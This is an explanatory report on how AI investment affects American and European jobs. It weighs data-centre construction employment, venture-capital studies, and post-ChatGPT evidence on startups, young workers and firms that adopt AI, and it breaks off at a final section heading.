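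Construction supports more jobs. At one job-year per $250,000 of construction spending, an illustrative figure close to the American average, $200 million supports 800 job-years. Goldman Sachs's estimates imply a lower number. The bank estimates that American AI hardware investment is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level and that construction employment related to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. That is about 460 construction jobs per $1 billion of hardware, or 370 for an $800 million order.

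A new data centre therefore supports roughly 480 to 910 American job-years for every $1 billion spent, or one for every $1.1 million to $2.1 million. The true number is higher because these figures leave out the makers of steel, transformers and cooling equipment. But in the invented example of 100 startups and one AI laboratory, suppliers would have had to provide a job-year for about every $228,000 to replace the lost jobs. Data centre spending would fall well short of that rate even if including the missing suppliers doubled the number of job-years.

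A developer with Anthropic's mix of costs would spend about 55% of every $1 billion on computing. If cloud companies put all of that money into new data centres, it would support 260 to 500 job-years there. The developer itself would support at most 115 more. The total of about 400 to 600 is still around a sixth of what the software startups supported on their own payrolls, before counting the startups' suppliers. This may understate the jobs that exist now, because hyperscalers are building ahead of demand and currently invest much more than AI developers pay them in rent.

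A finished data centre employs few people, mainly technicians who monitor the servers, engineers who manage the cooling, and security and maintenance workers. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the American Edge Project, a technology-industry advocacy group, that the boom will create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and 697,000 permanent jobs. The 4.7 million jobs can't plausibly all exist at the same time, since the whole American construction industry employs only about eight million people. But the ratio of about seven temporary jobs to each permanent one gives an idea of how much of the work ends when the building is finished.

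The power industry may provide longer-lasting work. Goldman Sachs estimates that the US will need about 500,000 more workers by 2030 to meet growing demand for electricity. Data centres are only one source of that demand, and employers may not find enough workers to fill all of those jobs.

### Layoffs and construction jobs at Goldman Sachs

In December 2026, the Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs reported 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI and 319,000 additional construction jobs exposed to data centres. The two numbers measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not show that AI has created 111,000 more jobs than it has destroyed.

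The 208,000 is a running total of layoffs that companies announced between May 2023 and October 2026 and blamed on AI. It includes people who have since found other work. Challenger, Gray & Christmas's count had reached about 193,000 by October 2026. Both counts depend on the reasons companies give and, as Lichtenberg points out, leave out hiring freezes and unfilled vacancies.

The 319,000 is an estimate of how many more people work in certain construction trades than would be expected from the trend in construction as a whole since 2022. The trades include electrical contractors and installers of heating and cooling systems. Many of these people work on hospitals, factories and offices, so the figure is not a count of workers on data-centre sites.

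The estimate also depends on employment elsewhere in construction. In a simplified example, electrical contractors employed one million people in 2022 and employ 1.15 million now. If construction employment as a whole grew by 5%, electrical contractors would be expected to employ 1.05 million, so they are 100,000 above trend. If a housing slump held overall growth to 2%, they would be 130,000 above trend with the same 1.15 million workers.

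This may explain part of the estimate's recent growth, from 212,000 jobs in the June report to 319,000 in the December report. That is about 18,000 a month, twice the pace Goldman reported in June. But non-residential trade contractors of all kinds added only 101,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, while employment in housebuilding fell. Other trades in Goldman's group may have grown faster, or the bank may have revised its data.

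Goldman Sachs's models of AI's overall effect on jobs are less encouraging than the figures of 208,000 and 319,000. In an earlier analysis, the bank estimated that AI had reduced American job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year, without fully counting data-centre hiring. By June the estimate was 11,000 a month. Lichtenberg attributes the improvement to construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month. If the 11,000 already includes those jobs, AI was reducing job growth in the rest of the economy by about 20,000 a month, and construction was offsetting less than half of that. These estimates are at least meant to include jobs that companies never filled, but they depend on a model of which jobs AI can do.

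Construction also has to keep accelerating to offset continued losses elsewhere, because the number of builders at work depends on how much is being built at the time. If companies built at the same pace next year as this year, they would need roughly the same number of builders, and construction would add no jobs to offset further losses in offices. If they built less, construction jobs would fall even though the existing data centres remained in use.

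For now, data-centre work is one of the few growing parts of the job market. Non-residential trade contractors added 8,800 jobs in November 2026, and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500, while total employment fell.

### Who gets the new jobs

Data centres are mostly creating work for different people from those losing it to AI. Goldman finds that AI is holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Data centres are adding work for electricians, heating and cooling installers and commercial builders. About two-thirds of American customer-service workers are women, compared with around 3% of electricians.

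The median electrician earned about $62,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with $133,000 for software developers and $43,000 for customer-service representatives. Retraining as an electrician would probably halve a software developer's pay but could raise a call-centre worker's by almost half. Large data-centre projects often pay more than the median, through overtime and travel allowances. But an electrical apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, longer than it takes to build most data centres.

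Location is another barrier. Technology companies cluster in expensive cities such as San Francisco, Seattle and New York, while many new data centres are far away because they need cheap land and a large supply of electricity. The company Hut 8, for example, is building an AI campus in St. Francisville, Louisiana, a town of fewer than 2,000 people. Specialised crews can travel from one site to the next, so visiting workers may receive much of the pay.

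## Studies of how venture capital changes employment

Tracing venture capital to payrolls shows which jobs it funds, but some of those jobs would exist without it. A startup that can't raise venture capital might borrow instead, or grow more slowly on its revenue. If the startup closes, its staff may find similar work at a competitor.

Strong demand can also increase both funding and hiring. If hospitals suddenly want a new kind of scheduling software, someone making a simple comparison would credit investors with jobs that came from the hospitals' orders. In a downturn, weak sales reduce both funding and hiring, and the drop in funding can look like the cause of the drop in hiring.

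Brown, Mozumdar and Tillemann-Dick (2025), in a study from the National Venture Capital Association and the University of North Carolina, found that some 95,000 American companies that had received venture capital since 1970 employed more than 5.3 million people in 2022. This count doesn't show how many of those jobs venture capital created, because investors chose companies they expected to grow, and many would have grown anyway.

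### Changes in funding that start with investors

Bai's *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* deals with the problem by looking for changes in funding that begin with the investor. Bai treats each industry in each metropolitan area, such as energy startups in Austin, as a separate market. To predict a market's funding, Bai takes each investor's share of the market's funding in an earlier year (2001, 2007 or 2013), multiplies it by the amount the investor now puts into startups everywhere else, and adds up the results.

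For example, SoftBank, a Japanese investor, closed a $93 billion fund in 2017, largely thanks to Saudi money, and made 74% more American investments in 2018 than in 2016. The venture firm New Enterprise Associates made only 15% more. A market where SoftBank was already a big investor in 2013 should therefore have received more new money than one that relied on New Enterprise Associates, even if its startups were no more promising. If hiring also rose faster there, the extra money is the likely reason.

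The method fails if investors with growing budgets were also better at picking markets that were about to boom. To reduce this risk, Bai compares markets in the same industry and year and allows for changes in each state's economy. Predicted funding was also almost unrelated to the schooling or earlier seniority of the workers in a market. These checks make the problem less likely but don't rule it out.

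### Hiring, departures and careers

Doubling a market's venture funding raised its startup employment by 39%, hiring by 31% and departures by 44%. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% range of about 13% to 62% for employment. In an average market, startups hired about 27 college-educated people a year and lost 14, so doubling venture funding would add roughly eight hires and six departures a year. The extra departures would offset about three-quarters of the extra hires.

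Surprisingly, a simple comparison of funding and hiring gives smaller effects, about 21% for employment and 20% for hiring. Bai suggests two reasons. Some other influence, such as government support for an industry, may raise hiring where venture capital is scarce. The method behind the 39% estimate may also give more weight to markets short of money, where extra funding makes the most difference. If so, that estimate is too high for markets with plenty of money, which today include AI in San Francisco.

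Bai scores each job title by how many years people usually take to reach it at firms of similar size in the same industry. The study uses this score instead of estimating wages because the online profiles it draws on list job titles but not pay. The score is a reasonable substitute, since Bai cites research in which job titles explained more than 90% of the variation in advertised wages.

People in science and technology jobs who joined startups when local funding was twice as high fell about nine months behind in their careers over the next five years. People in business and management jobs had no measurable setback. The slowdown was worst in occupations whose required skills change quickly, which suggests that engineers lose more than salespeople when a company and its technology fail. Many engineers now joining AI startups are taking the same risk.

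### When funding falls

Bai measured the effect of extra money, so the study gives only indirect evidence about what happens when money runs out. It includes charts of three booms: consumer startups in Boston before the financial crisis, energy startups around San Jose from 2006 to 2011, and financial technology in Chicago around 2015. In each case the rate of departures rose soon after funding peaked.

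Doubling local funding at the time of hiring also raised the chance that a new hire would leave within two years by 3.5 percentage points; the average chance was 41%. People hired when local funding was higher were less likely two years later to work at any company that had ever raised venture capital, a group that includes Google and Meta. Startups that first raised money in a boom failed more often, but this is a simple comparison, and booms may attract riskier companies. Some of the people startups hired in 2021 would therefore probably have lost their jobs even without improvements in AI.

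Ewens and Chen (2025), in *Venture Capital and Startup Agglomeration*, studied a cut in the supply of venture capital caused by a new rule that restricted banks from investing in it. The rule hurt regions that depended on banks. Venture firms one standard deviation more exposed to the rule raised funds that were 20% smaller. Startups could not fully replace the money, and some moved to other states, so a region can lose jobs without the country losing them.

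The fall in funding is probably too small to explain the whole fall in startup hiring. Funding in rounds under $100 million fell by 31% between 2021 and 2025, which would lower hiring by about 13% if Bai's estimate works equally well in reverse. Monthly hiring by startups on Carta fell by 57% between early 2022 and mid-2025. Even applying the top of Bai's range to the 54% fall in all non-AI funding gives only a 38% fall in hiring. Bai's method leaves out anything that affects all startups at once, such as higher interest rates or a general preference for small teams, so effects of that kind would have to explain the rest.

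### Jobs across a whole region

Total employment in a region is a better measure of venture capital's effect than the number of startup jobs, because people who join startups may have left other employers. The standard early study, *Venture Capital, Entrepreneurship, and Economic Growth* (Samila and Sorenson, 2011), covers 329 American metropolitan areas from 1993 to 2002.

Their method relies on university endowments and similar investors trying to keep a fixed share of their money in assets such as venture capital. When their other investments do well, they have to put more into venture funds to maintain that share, and they favour funds nearby. A good year for endowments therefore brings more venture capital to cities with many such investors, whatever the local startups are like.

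Doubling the number of companies that a region's investors funded raised total employment by 0.22% to 1.24%, depending on the method, and total pay by 0.48% to 3.78%. The 1.24% employment estimate, from the endowment method, is not statistically significant. One more funded company was associated with about 148 more jobs in the region. That is too many for one young startup, so other firms must have grown too. Samila and Sorenson suggest that employees leave to start their own companies and that other people copy them.

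Doubling the dollars invested had a far smaller effect, raising employment by between zero and 0.09%. This suggests that a region gains much more from eight small rounds than from four large ones.

Poelhekke and Wache (2023), in *The Impact of Venture Capital on Economic Growth*, found a much larger effect of the amount invested. They used data on American counties up to 2019 and recorded investment by the startup's location, whereas Samila and Sorenson used the investor's location. They used Facebook friendships to isolate the supply of money. For example, Reno, Nevada, has no active venture firms, but its residents have friends in California, so its startups should find it easier to raise money when Californian investors are spending more. With this method, they estimated that doubling venture funding raised a county's employment by 7%.

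The table compares the effects of a doubling.

| Study | What doubles | Jobs counted | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai | Dollars | Venture-backed startups | +39% |
| Samila and Sorenson | Companies funded | All employers in the metropolitan area | +0.22% to +1.24% |
| Samila and Sorenson | Dollars | All employers in the metropolitan area | 0 to +0.09% |
| Poelhekke and Wache | Dollars | All employers in the county | +7% |

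The 7% is probably too high. The 5.3 million people that Brown and colleagues counted were about 3.5% of American employees, so even a 39% increase in their number would add only about 1.4% to total employment. To reach 7%, other local employers would have to add about four times as many jobs as that. A county whose residents have many friends in San Francisco may also gain in other ways, for example by attracting remote workers or technology customers. Poelhekke and Wache control for a county's ties to rich places in general, but leaving out those controls makes their estimates about 50% larger, so these ties clearly matter and the controls may not account for all of them.

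They also estimate that each $1 million invested produced at least 40 jobs and $7 million of pay. The range for jobs has no upper limit because the friendship measure predicts the dollar amounts poorly. The estimate can't hold for today's funding. At that rate, the $104 billion rise in American venture investment between 2024 and 2025 would mean about four million more jobs a year later, but private employers added fewer than one million in the year to October 2026.

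### AI funding and hiring in Europe

The American studies all end before the AI boom. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) covers Europe from 2018 to 2025. It combines official employment figures with OECD data on AI venture capital and "relative AI hiring", an index based on LinkedIn profiles that compares growth in the hiring of people with AI skills to growth in all hiring.

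Countries with more AI venture capital in one year had a higher hiring index the next. Twice as much funding went with an index about 2.5 points higher (coefficient 3.60). Chance alone would produce a link this strong about one time in 20 (p-value 0.048). AI venture capital in an industry did not predict growth in that industry's employment (coefficient −0.388, p-value 0.299).

The evidence for the link with hiring is weak. The link disappears without controls for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all of them. It was also the only statistically significant result among four similar regressions, and four independent tests would produce at least one such result almost a fifth of the time even if there were no real effects.

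The employment result also doesn't show that AI funding has no effect on jobs, because the OECD's industry data record the investor's country. If a London fund backs a startup in Warsaw, the money counts as British while the jobs appear in Poland. Investors in Britain's IT infrastructure category alone accounted for about 54% of the European total in 2025.

### Why a hiring ratio cannot show displacement

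Even a strong link between funding and the hiring index would not show that funding creates AI jobs. The index is the growth rate of AI hiring minus the growth rate of all hiring. A country scores 8 if AI hiring grows by 10% and all hiring grows by 2%, but also if AI hiring shrinks by 2% and all hiring shrinks by 10%. The OECD publishes the score but not the two counts behind it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a high score comes from growth in AI hiring or a decline in other hiring.

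The same problem affects attempts to find out whether AI replaces workers by comparing the index with employment growth. Bertamini and colleagues prove that any such estimate is the sum of three parts:

estimated link with employment = business-cycle effect + displacement + shared shocks

The business-cycle effect arises because AI hiring and other hiring react differently to good and bad years. In the second country above, a recession could raise the index and cut employment without AI replacing anyone. Shared shocks change AI hiring and employment at the same time. This may have happened in 2022 and 2023, when European employers cut both AI hiring and hiring in general.

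An economist measuring displacement therefore has one equation with three unknowns. An estimate of −0.5 could come entirely from displacement or entirely from the business cycle. An estimate of zero could mean that nothing happened, or that displacement and a shared shock cancelled out. Adding more countries or years doesn't help, because every observation mixes all three parts.

If the OECD published the number of hires behind the index, economists could remove the error caused by the business cycle, though the error caused by shared shocks would remain. In some cases the estimate would get worse, because the two errors may have been cancelling each other out.

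Bertamini and colleagues compared a hiring index with employment growth in 24 countries from 2019 to 2024. A hiring index one standard deviation higher was associated with employment growth about 0.47 percentage points lower. A few small or volatile countries drive this apparent displacement. Estonia accounts for 61% of the influence on the estimate by one measure, and Türkiye for 47% by another. Weighted by influence, the 24 countries are equivalent to only two or three. Excluding Türkiye changes the estimate from −0.47 to −0.35, and excluding Estonia changes it to −0.73.

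Because the result depends on so few countries, the comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 to 2.1 points, two to four times the estimated effect. In newer data for 2021 to 2025, the link disappears without 2021, the year the European Union redesigned its employment survey. The OECD also seems to have revised the index without explanation. In at least 81 of the 208 cases that two versions share, the index is positive in one and negative in the other.

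### From medium-sized rounds to enormous ones

Most of the American evidence comes from years when investors spread their money over many medium-sized rounds, whereas most of the money now goes to a few enormous ones. Anthropic's $65 billion round in 2026 was larger than all American venture investment in 2019, which was $45.7 billion in Poelhekke and Wache's data.

The best reason not to apply the old estimates is that large AI developers spend a much smaller share of their money on staff. Another is Samila and Sorenson's finding that the number of companies funded affects employment much more than the sum invested. They also calculated how much venture capital a region can receive before another dollar adds less than a dollar to local pay. Only five regions exceeded even their highest estimate of that amount every year. Three of them, San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, are in the Bay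 Area, which now receives most American venture capital.

Large investors may also give startups less help. A Census Bureau working paper, *Dynamics of High-Growth Young Firms and the Role of Venture Capitalists* (2025), uses a model to attribute around 22% of the growth of venture-backed firms to their investors' management advice. A young company probably gains more from such advice than OpenAI does from a sovereign wealth fund's.

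*Startup Funding Rose 64 Percent While Hiring Fell 10 Percent* (Walker, 2026) reports these changes over three years at the more than 50,000 American startups on Carta. Funding and hiring had not diverged like this since at least 2013. Bai's estimate would predict about 20% more hiring, though it could still be right if hiring would have fallen even more without the extra money.

However, concentration isn't new. SoftBank was already writing very large cheques at the end of the period Bai studied, and Bai's results hold when Silicon Valley is left out. Ando and colleagues found that firms with both venture backing and advanced technology did best, which describes many AI companies. Employees who leave big AI developers could also found many startups, as Samila and Sorenson suggest happened at other companies in the 1990s, though those startups would take several years to employ many people.

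Most startups still raise ordinary sums, and Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* that venture capital has moved towards smaller, more frequent investments since ChatGPT's release. The older estimates are a reasonable guide to this part of the market, but the developers' own accounts are much better evidence for the largest rounds.

The number of new companies may therefore matter more for jobs than the record sums invested. If the number of American startups raising their first venture round doubles between 2024 and 2026, Samila and Sorenson's estimates imply 350,000 to two million more jobs nationwide. That could match the 385,000 jobs the information sector has lost since 2022. But the estimates compare regions, so they include jobs that moved from one region to another, and the recent deal counts are partly estimated. Seed-stage teams are also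 smaller than in 2021, so 350,000 is more realistic and may still be too high.

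## Firm and worker records since ChatGPT

Estimates from before the AI boom cannot show whether a startup still creates as many jobs now that AI can write much of its code and answer its customers. Researchers have since collected several years of records on firms and workers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most score each firm or occupation by its AI exposure, then compare how those with high and low scores fared before and after the release.

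Suppose a startup that writes marketing copy and another that builds laboratory instruments each had 20 employees in November 2022. Two years later, the copywriting startup has 19 and the instrument maker has 22. The method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the copywriting startup would also have reached 22 without AI. It estimates a loss of three jobs, or 14%, although the startup lost only one employee. If the copywriting startup had grown to 21, the method would still estimate a loss of one job.

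The estimate is valid only if the two startups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers can check whether their growth rates matched in earlier years, but not whether something else affected one of them more afterwards. Higher interest rates and the fall in venture funding reached startups at about the same time as ChatGPT. The estimate also assumes that AI doesn't affect the comparison group. If the instrument maker hires someone the copywriting startup let go, the move counts as both a loss for one and a gain for the other, which exaggerates the gap. Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out, so these studies can't show how many jobs AI has created or destroyed in total.

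A highly exposed firm may also make little use of AI. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, scored the annual reports of America's largest listed companies. In 2025, 11% had built AI deeply into their business and another 10% were using it to produce goods or services, up from a combined 5% in 2022.

### Startups founded before ChatGPT

Gupta and colleagues studied 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, which had about 11 employees and $3 million of funding on average. They used LinkedIn profiles collected by Revelio Labs to find each startup's mix of occupations just before ChatGPT's release. They combined this with estimates of how many of each occupation's tasks generative AI can do to calculate each startup's exposure, which averaged 31%.

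Exposed startups cut staff within two quarters of the release and had not recovered by August 2025. The estimated change in a startup's employment is:

change in employment = e^(−0.078 × exposure) − 1

A startup whose tasks were all exposed would have 7.5% fewer employees than one with no exposure. But hardly any startup comes close to full exposure. Gupta and colleagues report median exposure as 31% in one place and 40.5% in another, which implies 2.4% or 3.1% fewer employees. At a startup with 11 employees, that is at most about a third of one job.

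Startups exposed to AI shrank because more people left, while hiring barely changed. At full exposure, departures rose by about a quarter. Departing employees more often went at least six months without a new job, and more of them moved to lower-paid, less exposed work. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most did not leave by choice. Gaps on LinkedIn profiles measure unemployment imperfectly because people can be slow to update them, but that should also apply to people leaving less exposed startups.

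Junior employees and those doing hands-on work such as coding or analysis bore most of the losses. At full exposure, the share of staff at manager level or above rose by nearly two percentage points, from an average of 57%.

Fully exposed startups lost about 19% of their staff if a founder had a computer science degree, compared with 3% to 5% if the founders had no technical background. This is good but not conclusive evidence that AI was involved. Founders who can program were best placed to use the early tools, but they may also have hired more programmers during the boom and had more to cut.

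The speed of the effect is harder to explain. The gap opened in the first quarter after ChatGPT's release, when technology layoffs were near their peak. OpenAI did not let other companies build on the model behind ChatGPT until March 2023. Startups could use the chatbot itself before then, but few are likely to have reorganised their staff around it within weeks. Some founders may have cut jobs because they expected AI to improve, and others may have been short of money.

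At full exposure, a startup's chance of raising venture capital rose by 21% of its earlier average, and the total raised grew by about 50%. Contributions to the startups' code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software, rose by 64%, although only a fifth of the startups could be matched to GitHub accounts. If AI caused these changes, it has weakened the link between funding and hiring, because the startups that raised more money also shed staff.

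Older companies responded less. Among 464,877 American firms of all ages, the estimated loss at full exposure was about 12% for firms up to five years old and 3% for the oldest firms with more than 1,000 employees. Firms aged 6 to 25 showed no clear effect. Startups may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of the economy, at least over the first few years.

### More new firms, with fewer people in each

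To see whether new startups replaced the lost jobs, Gupta and colleagues divided the country into 8,665 markets, each one industry in one state. In markets with above-median exposure, about 6% more startups were founded per quarter after ChatGPT, relative to other markets. The new startups were 7% smaller than before, but their greater number raised employment at new startups by 5%. Total startup employment was 0.5% lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

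That result is stronger evidence against a large net loss than for an exact balance, and it rests on fewer controls than the comparison of individual startups. The size of the increase also depends on the measure used. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, a summary from the university where three of the four economists work, reports a 7% increase in the number of active startups. In the later paper, the total stock of startups rose by only about 1%.

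Venture firms seem to have encouraged the change. Those that had invested mainly in exposed markets made about 8% more first investments, but these were 12% smaller on average, and the total they invested did not clearly change.

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (*Prompted to Start*, 2026) find a larger increase in startups. They measure an industry's exposure to AI by the tasks people use Anthropic's Claude for, and they count all new firms, including the many that never seek venture capital. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of new firms rose by over 20% more in industries with above-median exposure than in other industries. The increase came from small firms and was stronger in states with little venture capital, which suggests that AI lets some founders start firms without investors.

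The effect looks smaller in official figures. Applications for the tax number that American employers need rose 3.8% more in exposed sectors than in others. These figures cover about 20 broad sectors, so they could hide larger changes in narrow industries such as software. But not every business that applies opens, and business directories like the one behind the 20% estimate may record some kinds of firm sooner than others. The true effect on the number of new firms could be anywhere between 3.8% and 20%.

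Bena and colleagues emphasise job growth at firms less than two years old. Employment at these firms rose by 7.4% more in exposed industries, and average pay by about 5% more. Neither changed significantly at older firms. If firms less than two years old employ 4% of an industry's workers, a 7.4% rise in their employment adds about 0.3% to the industry's total.

The job growth may also not extend to the kind of startup that investors fund. In a separate sample from the startup database Crunchbase, new startups in exposed fields had nearly 25% fewer employees than they otherwise would have. If there were 20% more startups and each had 25% fewer employees, total employment would fall by about 10% instead of rising by 7.4%. Both figures can be right because they come from different sets of firms, but they suggest that the extra jobs are mostly at ordinary small businesses.

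Marchesi and Tang, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, also find that exposed industries gained more new firms after ChatGPT's release. They compared American industries from late 2021 to the third quarter of 2023. Closures did not change, and workers in exposed occupations became more likely to turn self-employed. The data cover less than a year after the release, which is too short to tell whether the new firms lasted.

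*When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation with the same title as a working paper by Marchesi and Tang, finds an increase of over 10% in new firms. It measures exposure to AI by how much AI can help with the work of starting a business, based on entrepreneurship handbooks and checked against a survey of 582 new entrepreneurs. The increase was concentrated in industries where founders need to experiment a lot, with no evidence that it came from capital moving between industries. New firms in these industries were also more likely to survive and grew faster, which makes it less likely that the extra firms were just side projects.

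Many of the newest firms may never employ anyone, however. Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, compared applications to start a business in October 2022 and March 2026 across 19 sectors. Applications rose by 46% in professional services, which are highly exposed, and by 7% in construction, which is not. But applications that included a plan to pay wages fell in the country as a whole. His estimate for those applications is:

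percentage change = −27.6 + 10.9 × exposure score

The scores run from −2 for farming to about 2 for finance. Exposed sectors therefore did better than others, but even finance would be expected to have about 5% fewer applications from people planning to hire. Gallacher can't rule out that other trends favoured exposed sectors. In a finer breakdown of 83 industries, applications were already rising faster in the exposed ones during the pandemic, probably because remote work helped office-based businesses.

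Small teams seem to be normal among the newest businesses. In *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, an analysis by the payroll company Gusto, Bowen (2026) found that firms started in 2024 in industries that use AI had about 6% fewer employees after a year than firms started in 2023. In *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, Kim and Kang (2026) studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because more people launched products alone, but teams still took most of the top rankings. If successful products still need teams, some of the new one-person firms may hire later.

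### Workers in their early twenties

The best-known evidence on workers comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that remained ADP clients from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and compare workers of different ages.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the three least exposed groups. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable gap. Firms caused the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, and did not cut base pay.

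An earlier version of the study found a 16% decline, which people still widely quote. That figure is not comparable with 19%, because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. On the newer, simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% less than a year later.

Occupations where people mainly use AI to do the work for them account for the decline. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with work they still do themselves. This is one of the better reasons to think AI is involved, since high interest rates would not obviously reduce employment in only one of these two groups of exposed occupations.

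Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect, and they point out several weaknesses in their evidence. Occupations more and less exposed to AI were already diverging around the time of the pandemic, although by November 2022 they had returned to about their earlier relative position. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations that require similar education, which could mean that the underlying problem is a weak market for graduates, or that AI is best at what people learn in college. The gap is also larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the trend is not going away, whatever it is.

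Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. Training a new graduate is harder when colleagues work from home, and the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can do. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes research by Lambert and Schindler on hiring in four English-speaking countries that found remote work explained the fall in entry-level employment better than AI did. The two job characteristics had a correlation of 0.7, which makes their effects hard to separate. The ADP gap persists after controlling for remote work, but because the two overlap so much, the result can depend on how well each is measured.

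Danish evidence points the other way. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to government records of pay and hours. It found no significant effect of AI chatbots on either, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. But because the study follows people who already had jobs, it would largely miss graduates whom nobody hired. Its surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were common. It therefore conflicts with claims that AI was already cutting established workers' pay or hours, but much less with a decline in entry-level hiring.

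In a survey of American executives that the Atlanta Fed (2026) describes, 78% of firms were using AI, and executives reported little impact on employment. On average, they expected AI to reduce their headcount by 1.2% over the next three years. Executives may not notice the effects of hiring decisions spread across many departments, but they would presumably notice large effects.

### Companies that pay for AI

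Firms classed as exposed to AI may not use it, but payment records can identify firms that buy it. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) combines spending data from Ramp, a company card and bill payment provider, with staffing records from Revelio Labs for 21,559 American firms. It counts a firm as adopting AI once the firm has spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months.

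The third of adopters that spent most per employee increased their headcount by 10.2% on average over the next two years, compared with similar spenders that had not yet started. Their entry-level headcount rose by 12%. The other adopters showed no significant change.

| | Never adopted | Lighter spenders | Heavier spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average employees | 104 | 193 | 27 |
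| Monthly AI spending per employee | | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Median growth in the year before | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Change in headcount after adoption | | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |

The heavier spenders were small firms that were already growing fast. Comparing them with later adopters removes only some of that difference. The two groups were already on significantly different paths in three of the 11 pre-adoption months that the researchers checked, and chance alone would usually produce one such month at most. Steele and Cruz also doubt that such small sums could cause so much growth.

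The AI spending is hard to reconcile with the extra hiring. A heavier spender with 27 employees paid about $900 a month for AI at first, or $11,000 a year. A 10.2% increase in headcount is nearly three extra employees, who would cost about $340,000 a year at the group's average salary. Spending on AI probably grew later, and a cheap tool can sometimes make a business much more profitable. But more likely, most of these firms were gaining money or customers, and bought software and hired people at the same time.

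Venture capital could explain much of the job growth linked to AI adoption. About 34% of adopters had venture backing, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. A startup that has just raised money typically hires, and may also buy AI subscriptions for all its staff. The researchers controlled for a firm's sector but not for when it raised money, so their estimate of AI's effect would include jobs that came from the funding.

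Their result is still useful evidence against the claim that heavy use of AI quickly led most small firms to shed staff, since these firms should then have grown more slowly than they did. It is weaker evidence about the wider economy. The heavier spenders employed about 44,000 people in total, so a 10.2% gain is roughly 4,500 jobs, while the lighter spenders employed about 17 times as many people and showed no gain.

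Revelio Labs also publishes monthly estimates of American employment, built from online professional profiles. These can show a change in hiring before official statistics do, but they track total employment and can't by themselves show whether AI caused the change. Kharazian and colleagues cite them among the benchmarks that Revelio's staffing records closely match. Because the estimates and the staffing records come from the same company, this is a weaker check than a match with government payroll data.

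### Why the results can all be true

The table shows the main estimates. Each is a difference from a less exposed group, except the last, which compares firms that adopted AI earlier with firms that adopted it later.

| Study | Group | Difference in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Startups founded 2018 to 2021, at median exposure | −2.4% to −3.1% |
| Gupta and colleagues | All startups in exposed markets | −0.5% (not significant) |
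| Bena and colleagues | Firms less than two years old | +7.4% |
| Bena and colleagues | Older firms | No significant change |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22 to 25 | −19% |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Heavier spenders on AI | +10.2% |

Some studies can find that new startups offset job losses at older ones while others find that young workers are doing badly, partly because the studies cover different employers. The main ADP sample includes only firms that were clients in every month since January 2021, so it leaves out every startup founded since then. It also overrepresents large firms. The sample would clearly show a fall in graduate hiring at large companies, but not a surge of four-person startups.

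The new jobs also seem to go to different people from those who lost theirs. Gupta and colleagues find that the share of managers and senior staff rose by 0.5 percentage points across all startups in exposed markets, so the new firms did not simply rehire the junior staff that older ones let go. Bena and colleagues find that software developers' share of jobs at new startups rose from 6.6% to 11.3%. These startups probably prefer developers with several years' experience to new graduates, because a firm with four people has little time to train anyone.

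Ramp's 12% rise in entry-level jobs seems to contradict the ADP figures because the two measure different things. Ramp's figure relies on Revelio data, which classify jobs as entry-level by title and seniority, so a 45-year-old sales assistant counts, while ADP records a worker's age. The firms also differ, since the Ramp result comes from fast-growing companies with about 27 employees.

A large employment loss among young workers can also have little effect on total employment. If workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs make up 3% of a workforce, a 19% shortfall lowers total employment by about 0.6%. In the ADP sample, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, against 6% overall. This is a slight slowdown in the totals, but a 23-year-old looking for work as a programmer would face a much worse market.

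Some of the 19% gap comes from young people choosing different occupations. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at ADP's clients fell by only about 2%, although it grew for every older group. The switch may still matter a great deal to the graduate, because the exposed jobs often pay more.

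### AI or the funding slump?

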